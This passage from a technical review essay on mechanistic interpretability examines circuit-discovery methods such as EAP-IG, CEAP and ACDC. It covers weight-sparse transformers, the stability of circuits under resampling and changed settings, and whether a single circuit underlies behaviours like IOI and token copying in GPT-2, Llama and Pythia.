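EAP-IG remains a common baseline, and Seth and colleagues made it the recommended default in CircuitKIT in 2026. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner, which trains a ranking by patching sets of components together, from large sets to smaller ones. On the benchmark's public test set, one untuned run achieved better CMD than the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution,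 another 2026 method. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also damaged the target task more, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't list CPR among the improvements, and they criticise it for rewarding overshoot.

### Why EAP-IG can rank high and still fail

Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict the benchmark. They tested models on copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%.

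They attribute this to keeping the k edges with the highest scores, which may not connect. The benchmark instead builds EAP-IG's circuits backwards from the output and removes disconnected parts. The copying result is therefore evidence only against EAP-IG with top-k selection.

The measures also differ, since the copying test requires the right token to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while the benchmark compares the logits of just two answers. A circuit can score the right answer above the alternative and still score some third token higher.

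The benchmark also gives small circuits very little weight, because it measures size on a linear scale. A method whose circuits score 0 at every tested size up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03. EAP-IG has the same CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, where 2% is already 650 edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same criticism and propose a logarithmic scale. The low weight on small circuits can't explain the whole conflict, because the copying circuits kept up to about 9% of the edges in these models, and failure up to that size would noticeably raise the CMD.

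Mueller and colleagues did not rank ACDC, so their benchmark doesn't show that EAP-IG beats it. Running both methods on the copying task with backwards selection would show how much of the gap comes from disconnected edges. Until then, EAP-IG is a reasonable way to rank edges, but a researcher who wants a small circuit should test it directly.

### Training models to have readable circuits

A different approach is to train a language model whose circuits are simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, fixing the removed parts at their average values. At any given level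 of performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons and channels, and nine edges:

1. The first MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either type of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
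2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuits did the tasks with everything else ablated, and removing them severely damaged performance. A circuit for closing nested lists gave stronger evidence. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The intact sparse model made these errors, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers chose the circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

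Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third, but found that pruning can create a mechanism the original model didn't have. In one test, Drori pruned for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The resulting circuit had over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

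Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the model had to choose a pronoun for the first person. A circuit can do this by detecting the gender of the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning. Drori set pruned nodes to zero rather than to their average values, and acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights, and they don't refute the successful prediction about long lists.

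There is only preliminary evidence that these circuits explain ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, which involved ending a line of code with a colon. The errors on long lists suggest a shared weakness, but other mechanisms could also fail on such lists.

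Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this isn't true of ordinary models.

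## Stability of repeated searches

Most of the circuits described so far come from one search on one set of prompts. Repeating the search with new prompts or slightly different settings often changes the circuit. The more it changes, the less meaning anyone should read into an individual edge.

### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a found circuit as an estimate from a sample. Patching an edge e on one pair of prompts gives its exact effect on that pair, S(e, x, x′), where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. The search tries to estimate the edge's average effect:

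μ(e) = the mean of S(e, x, x′) over all the prompts and corruptions that represent the task

Nobody can run every such prompt, so the search averages over a finite dataset, usually using an attribution score instead of the exact effect. A selection rule, such as keeping the k largest averages, then determines the circuit.

Repeated searches can give different results for two reasons. One is sampling variation, since different prompts from the same source give different averages. The other is sensitivity to settings, since a different attribution method, corruption or selection rule can give a different circuit on the same prompts. Using more prompts reduces sampling variation but not sensitivity to settings. For example, changing the kind of corruption changes μ(e) itself.

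Suppose a circuit keeps three edges. Two of them score far above the rest, and edges A and B compete for the last place.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Edge B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The search keeps edge A. If a new sample contains prompt 2 twice and omits prompt 1, A's average falls to 0.36, B's rises to 0.58, and the search keeps B instead. The two resulting circuits share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. In a circuit of 100 edges, swapping one edge would leave the index at 0.98. Instability therefore depends on how many edges lie near the cutoff and on the size of the circuit.

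### How much effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues first calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on IOI and greater-than. Across prompts, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds more variation.

The exact effects vary because an edge really can matter more on some prompts than on others. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and an average over 1,000 has one of about 3%. Either average is precise enough to keep a strong edge in the circuit, but not to rank many edges whose averages differ by 1% or 2%.

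### Resampling and paraphrasing

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original, picking prompts at random with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

Each cell below gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, then the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The two rows of means leave out combinations with missing results.

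| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42, 21% | 0.74, 24% | 0.64, 22% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33, 21% | 0.51, 18% | 0.85, 17% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67, 11% | 0.88, 3% | 0.89, 1% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39, 66% | 0.86, 15% | 0.88, 16% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34, 69% | 0.76, 22% | 0.74, 18% |
| Mean of the five above | 0.43, 38% | 0.75, 16% | 0.80, 15% |
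| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00, 8% | 1.00, 6% | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66, 80% | 0.80, 77% | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69, 75% | 0.77, 74% | – |
| Mean of all eight | 0.56, 44% | 0.79, 30% | – |

Of the changes to the data, bootstrap resampling had the largest effect. Two circuits of equal size share 60% of their edges if their Jaccard index is 0.43, and 89% if it is 0.80. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than the specific edges are under resampling.

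I doubt that the table shows this. The bootstrap is designed to imitate fresh samples of the same size, so new datasets should give about as much variation. They gave much less, and the error of Llama's circuits on IOI also fell from 66% to 15%. The new datasets therefore probably differed from the original in size or content, which would mean that the columns differ in more than the kind of resampling.

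Some rows are also weak evidence about the stability of working circuits. On IOI and agreement, the bootstrap circuits for Llama disagree with the model on at least 66% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect failed searches to return the same circuit twice. GPT-2 small's perfect stability on agreement is also weak evidence, because in a related experiment EAP-IG's circuit for that task was a single edge. The clearest evidence of instability comes from greater-than in Llama and IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuits match the model on most prompts but still change noticeably under the bootstrap.

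Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability gets worse in larger models. This finding is tentative because the GPT-2 small results cover only two tasks, one of which is solved by a single edge.

### Changing the settings

In the next experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the method. The table shows the results for the greater-than task in Llama Instruct. The researchers compared every circuit with a median circuit, shown in the first row. The shared-edge counts are calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

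| Change from the first row | Edges | Shared with first row | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: EAP-IG, summed scores, mean values | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Corrupted values | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Corrupted values, two gradients only | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Corrupted values, EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Separate mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 41% |
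| Corrupted values, blending activations | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Corrupted values, median score | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 20% |

A low index can have different causes. The circuit in the second row has only edges from the first circuit, but fewer of them. The circuit in the last row is also smaller, but seven of its ten edges don't appear in the first.

The search settings seem to affect the circuit at least as much as the sample does. In Llama Instruct, the circuits from the six alternative settings had an average overlap with the median circuit of 0.31 on greater-than, 0.31 on IOI and 0.71 on agreement. The bootstrap figures were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.69. Comparing circuits with a median tends to give higher overlap than comparing them in pairs, so the settings probably have a larger effect than these averages suggest.

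The strength of the corruption also affects stability. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompt with random noise added to the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. Weak and strong noise test different behavior, since a component may respond to a large disturbance but not to a small one.

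Repeated searches do find some of the same edges. When the researchers varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits that together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The edge from MLP 10 to the output appeared in 92% of the circuits, and the edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10 in 89%. Both fit the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced by hand. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits.

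### Better scores for resampled prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation and traces each to a different cause. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when new prompts come from the same source. Rephrasing variance is the change in the circuit when the prompts follow a different template. Sample-wise variance occurs when a fixed circuit's faithfulness differs greatly from prompt to prompt.

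They blame part of the resampling variance on the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG applies one average slope to an activation's total change. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), instead multiplies the change within each step between the corrupted and clean inputs by the slope at that step, then adds up the products:

EAP-IG score = (total change in a) × (average slope)

CEAP score = Σ (change in a during the step) × (slope at the step)

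The example below rescales one from their proof. The output is the sum of what edges A and B contribute, and each step shows the change in activation multiplied by the slope.

| Edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 1 × 1 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 | 2 |
| B | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 |

Most of A's change happens where the output is flat, but EAP-IG still counts that change toward A's score and so ranks A above B. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here. The theorem doesn't cover branches that interact or how much edge scores vary between samples.

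The evidence that CEAP has lower variance than EAP-IG is experimental. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, ran both methods on each set and compared the six pairs of circuits from each method. They tested agreement, IOI and greater-than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in some cases and about equally in others, but were no more faithful overall. Both methods used 200 steps along the path, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG, so it is unclear how much of the gain in overlap would remain with five steps.

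### When variation reflects the model

Circuits found with CEAP still vary when prompts are rephrased. Wu and colleagues think a better score would not remove this variance, because the model uses different edges for different templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A search that returned one circuit for all the templates would be more stable, but it would hide this difference. The researchers therefore recommend running the search separately for each template.

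In one case, researchers took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". The circuits for the two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, but with the first prompt's circuit, the wrong forms were more probable by 0.22.

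Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases. First, Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If every dataset mixes similar templates in similar proportions, a search can return the same combined circuit each time, even though no single prompt uses all of it. Second, the agreement templates differ in grammatical structure, which is a bigger change than rewording.

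Wu and colleagues argue that a task has endless possible templates, so a comprehensive circuit for it may be out of reach. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says in its ICML abstract that finding one is impossible. Their evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, because endless templates could still share a few circuits, as the two groups in the agreement task suggest.

They also tested whether OpenAI's weight-sparse models use one circuit for all templates. On closing a quotation, the average overlap across templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. On a second coding task, it was 0.39 in both. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks.

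They consider sample-wise variance largely harmless because the most extreme scores come from dividing by a number close to zero, which happens when the full model scores the right answer barely above the wrong one. On one agreement prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27 and a larger one missed it by about 80, even though the search had used only that prompt. Across prompts, the worst ratios generally occurred where the full model's margin was small, not where differences in output were large.

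Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit of fixed size omits more of the total contribution when the model's preference is weak. When the preference is strong, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while minor edges contribute about the same. Minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total on prompts where the preference is weak. The researchers call this selective contribution scaling.

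They therefore prefer to divide the circuit's average by the model's average, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification (IOI), although errors in opposite directions can then cancel out.

### Keeping the edges that most runs agree on

Another remedy is to run the search many times and keep the edges that recur. Nikankin and colleagues used a simple version of this in the 2025 shared task, dropping edges whose sign was uncertain across resamples. *Certified Circuits* adds a guarantee. It deletes each prompt with probability p, searches for a circuit using the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then keeps the edges that appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs.

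The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced prompts:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For IOI in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.90 and p was 0.95, which gives r = 9. According to the theorem, the kept edges stay certified after up to nine such changes. The proof shows only that each edge would still appear in more than half of the runs, though perhaps not in 90% of them.

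The certified circuits first reached their best accuracy with far fewer edges than circuits from a single EAP-IG run. They needed 12.9% of the model's edges for IOI instead of 30%, and 1% for greater-than instead of 4%. At these sizes, both methods got every test prompt right. Saving and reusing the scores for each input keeps the extra computing time low. In a vision model, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one.

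However, the dataset had just 100 prompts, so the deletion rate for IOI left about five prompts per run, and the rate of 0.99 for greater-than left about one. To be certified at the 0.99 rate, an edge must be one the search selects from almost any single prompt, which is stricter than requiring a high average effect.

Voting can also remove edges that the circuit needs. If half the runs keep one branch of an OR gate and half keep the other, neither branch gets enough votes and the final circuit includes neither. A consensus circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, even if the circuit from every run was faithful.

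### Bagging attribution graphs

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to attribution graphs, but varies the pruning thresholds instead of the prompts. The method builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, and scores each edge's stability as the share of pruned graphs that contain it. The strict consensus keeps only edges that appear in every pruned graph. The whole procedure takes 5.5% longer than a single attribution run.

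The consensus of several pruned graphs, meaning the edges common to all of them, adds no information if each graph contains the next stricter one, because the consensus is then the strictest graph. Parekh found this on all 50 prompts tried in Gemma-2-2B with three nested settings. Parekh then paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single pruned graph on only eight prompts.

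Requiring more agreement between searches shrinks the circuit quickly. The table comes from a run with 25 settings. "Influence retained" is the kept edges' share of the total absolute edge weight in the full graph, so it measures coverage of the graph, not a causal effect.

| Minimum share of pruned graphs | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,178 | 90% |
| 50% | 1,588 | 82% |
| 100% | 180 | 72% |

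Some of the discarded edges matter. In a run with three settings, 625 edges appeared in every graph and carried 47% of the influence of all the edges that survived at least one pruning. Another 6,214 appeared in only one or two graphs and carried 45%. Adding a second round of edges to the consensus raised the influence retained from 78% to 96%, but it also increased the circuit from 625 edges to 36,350, which is too many for a readable graph.

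Patching gives some evidence that the consensus nodes matter causally. Over 20 prompts, restoring their activations raised the target logit by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. With another kind of corruption, the increases were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4, and restoring the consensus nodes raised the logit more than restoring random nodes on only 12 of the 20 prompts. Stability across thresholds can't correct an error in the original graph, because every pruned version inherits it.

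### Reporting uncertainty

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to publish stability figures with every circuit. They recommend running at least 100 bootstrap resamples and reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, along with the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8. In their own bootstrap experiment, only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit reached that threshold. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test alternatives and vary the strength of the corruption.

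A single cutoff is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. Swapping one edge in a three-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.5, while two random circuits that each keep 30% of a model's edges have an index of about 0.18 by chance. The index also counts every edge equally, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, so it can miss a core of edges that stays the same while others change. Publishing the circuit's size and how often each edge appears would let readers see that core. Researchers also have to report faithfulness, because a method that returned the same edges for every task would be perfectly stable.

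### Does it matter which edges change?

Changes among edges near the cutoff are often harmless if the circuit still does the same job. These edges have nearly equal average scores, so swapping one for another should usually make little difference. Someone who only wants a small set of parts that can do the task can use either version.

Five circuits with different edges all had an error of 20% in the settings table, which seems to support the reply. But they also had the same KL divergence to two significant figures, although they ranged from 10 edges to 23. One explanation is that circuits this small barely affect the output, which then depends almost entirely on the corrupted values everywhere else. Scoring a circuit with no edges would test this. If it also had an error of 20%, the agreement would not be evidence that the circuits preserve the model's function.

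Even when circuits from repeated searches really do agree in function, this shows only whether their edges are sufficient to reproduce the behavior. An engineer who wants to edit a particular head also needs to know that the head will still be in the circuit when someone else runs the search. Two circuits with different edges may carry the same signals by different routes, but only directly comparing what their parts compute could show this.

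## Uniqueness of the circuit for a behaviour

Unstable searches would matter less if they were all approximating the same circuit. Phrases such as "the IOI circuit" suggest that there is only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the name Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that each behaviour comes from a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism inside the model. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They argue that benchmarks build in this assumption by scoring searches against one correct circuit or by rewarding the smallest one. That is a little unfair, since a researcher can look for the smallest circuit without believing that it is the only one.

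### Three explanations for two circuits

Suppose two searches return circuits A and B, which share almost no edges but can each do the task alone. This could happen for different reasons:

- **A spare part:** The intact model uses A, and B takes over only when A is damaged, as some backup heads do in IOI.
- **Parallel circuits:** The intact model uses both A and B, and either one is enough.
- **One mechanism with several outlines:** The model does a single calculation that involves more edges than a circuit needs to pass the test, so different searches keep different parts of it.

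One mechanism can produce several different circuits when effects add up, as they mostly did for the neurons that Yavuz tested. Suppose ten edges each add 0.5 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes if its edges add at least 2.5 in total. Any five edges are then enough, so a single sum of ten numbers gives 252 different five-edge circuits.

### Every circuit in a small network

In a tiny network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count those that reproduce the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

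They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if an output of 1 or more counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. An interpretation is valid if every neuron's gate agrees with the gates that feed it. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

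The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each candidate match with interchange interventions, in which changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network had to give the same output. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, some for each. So even this causal test wasn't enough to determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

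When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to do many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

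These counts exaggerate the number of competing explanations. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and few people would call that a new explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse explanations still left more than one. They add that competing explanations may be tolerable if each one lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

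The remedy depends on why several explanations fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations when there are too few observations to choose between them, and making more targeted interventions when several pathways can each produce the behaviour. A preference for small circuits can't choose between such pathways in an OR gate, because the two circuits that each keep one input are the same size.

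### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, which trains a switch for every edge, and then ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing edges:

overlap loss = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the search switches edge e on. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if its benefit outweighs the penalty.

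Two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Each still chose the right name on every test prompt with the rest of the model set to zero. On a range of grammar tasks and the Python documentation task, pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.11, and the circuits were at least 91% accurate.

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The IOI circuits share twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing. The paper nevertheless describes this overlap as close to chance. The circuits also use many of the same components, with an index of 0.64 when we count components instead of edges. Chance would give about 0.54, because each circuit includes around 70% of all components.

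Removing either circuit lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with two independent circuits. Removing A leaves all but 96 of B's edges in place, yet the model can't do the task. The shared edges may be essential, or setting A's edges to zero may also disrupt the rest of B. Removing only the edges that A does not share with B would show which explanation is right.

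### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then repeated the IOI search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit found with the penalty. That number rose to 20 without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

Their results suggest otherwise. The 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Their IOI results for other methods also show that how much the circuits agree depends heavily on how the search works.

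| Search | Average edges | Edges in every run | Share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, zeros | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| DiscoGP, zeros and overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 1% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC, corrupted values | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for the right name | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for matching the full output | 499 | 226 | 45% |

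The share falls as runs are added, so the fairest comparisons are between rows for the same method. ACDC's circuits agree with one another much more when ablation uses corrupted values instead of zeros. Edge Pruning's circuits agree much more when they have to match the model's whole output distribution. Much of the variety among circuits therefore comes from lenient tests.

Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 shared edges and found a circuit of only three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to MLP 0, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model.

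The zeros probably explain how this circuit works. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key inputs, so the head attends equally to all positions. It should then lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" gets the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves the task with a part that works against the right answer in the intact model.

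Wang and colleagues built prompts that repeat both names to cause errors in GPT-2 small, and these prompts could test this explanation. The full model usually still assigns the right name a higher probability than the other name, but a circuit that only counts names should do little better than chance.

The paper also argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This pattern is odd for three edges in a row, since removing one already stops the signal along that path. It needs an explanation before it can support a claim about redundancy.

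When the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can choose it by position without detecting which name repeats.

### Can a search build its own solution?

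Trained switches can produce a solution that the intact model does not use. Drori's pruned circuit that predicted "is" after male names and "when" after female names was one example. In a more extreme example, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, kept a transformer's weights random and only chose which ones to switch off. With a fixed pretrained embedding layer, the resulting networks reached 98% and 92% of the scores of two trained transformers on translation tasks. The random weights had never been trained, so choosing which ones to switch off must have created most of the translation mechanism.

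A search over edges has much less freedom than a search over weights, because a model has far fewer edges, but the danger remains. When Conmy and colleagues scrambled a model's weights, a method that trains a mask still made some progress towards the original behaviour, especially when it replaced the removed activations with zeros. The overlap-penalised search also trains a mask and replaces activations with zeros.

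*Break It Down* (2023) describes a suitable control, training the same masks on randomly initialised models. Running the overlap-penalised search on a scrambled GPT-2 small would show how many low-overlap circuits the search can produce without any learned structure to find.

The objection doesn't explain all of the variety, because ACDC trains no masks and its circuits still change when only the order of the heads within each layer changes. The table does suggest, though, that there would be much less variety without trained masks.

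### The existence theorem

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that many low-overlap circuits can support the same task. The proof has four steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same logits.
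3. If enough circuits fall in one cell, at least two of them must have few edges in common.
4. If the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change the answer.

Two circuits in the same cell match each other, but both could be wrong. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the logits of pruned circuits stay close to those of the full model, which is much of what has to be proved. Its formal statement also assumes that there are two matching sets of edges with little overlap. The other premises leave out normalisation and treat edge effects as additive, which excludes AND and OR gates.

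The counting argument in step 2 also fails on datasets of ordinary size. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per component, or 156 edges for GPT-2 small, which gives about 10^47 possible circuits. With two logits per prompt and ten cells per logit, each prompt multiplies the number of cells by 100, so 24 prompts give 10^48 cells, more than the number of circuits.

Even if its premises hold, the theorem isn't evidence for parallel mechanisms. If every edge only adds its own amount, the model computes one large sum and each circuit is a subset of the terms, as in the example with ten edges.

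### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges work differently. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data, or from a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

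In the table below, overlap is the average Jaccard index. The strict core contains only the edges found in all five conditions, and the last column shows the core's accuracy as a share of the full circuit's.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands | Strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
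| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Circuits generally overlap less in larger models, even when both searches use the same band. Using different bands lowers the overlap by only a further 0.01 to 0.03, and on average circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own. The accuracy figures therefore give little support to the idea that the model has a special circuit for rare words, though a comparison of edges alone might suggest one. In the 1.4B model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words.

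The strict core of the 1.4B model performs badly on its own. But keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M. The heads that do the copying are also stable. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt back to the target belong to the strict core. The edges that change between bands mostly involve attention heads, often ones that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

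A source-level test would have hidden this variation. Under that test, the measured accuracy of the 1.4B model's strict core rises from about 12% to about 97%, so a researcher using it would mistake the core for a complete circuit and miss that it depends on edges that vary between searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's specific edges to the strict core, and accuracy on other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. They define specific edges as those found in a single condition, but in every model the gain on the band itself equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added edges included some that several bands share, which would make the high transfer less surprising.

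The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the end of a prompt with its value from a prompt in another band. In models with more than 70M parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for every band, but it may still compute the answer differently in each.

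A positive control provides good evidence that the method can separate very different mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The control is weaker evidence that the method can distinguish similar mechanisms, such as two groups of heads that both copy words.

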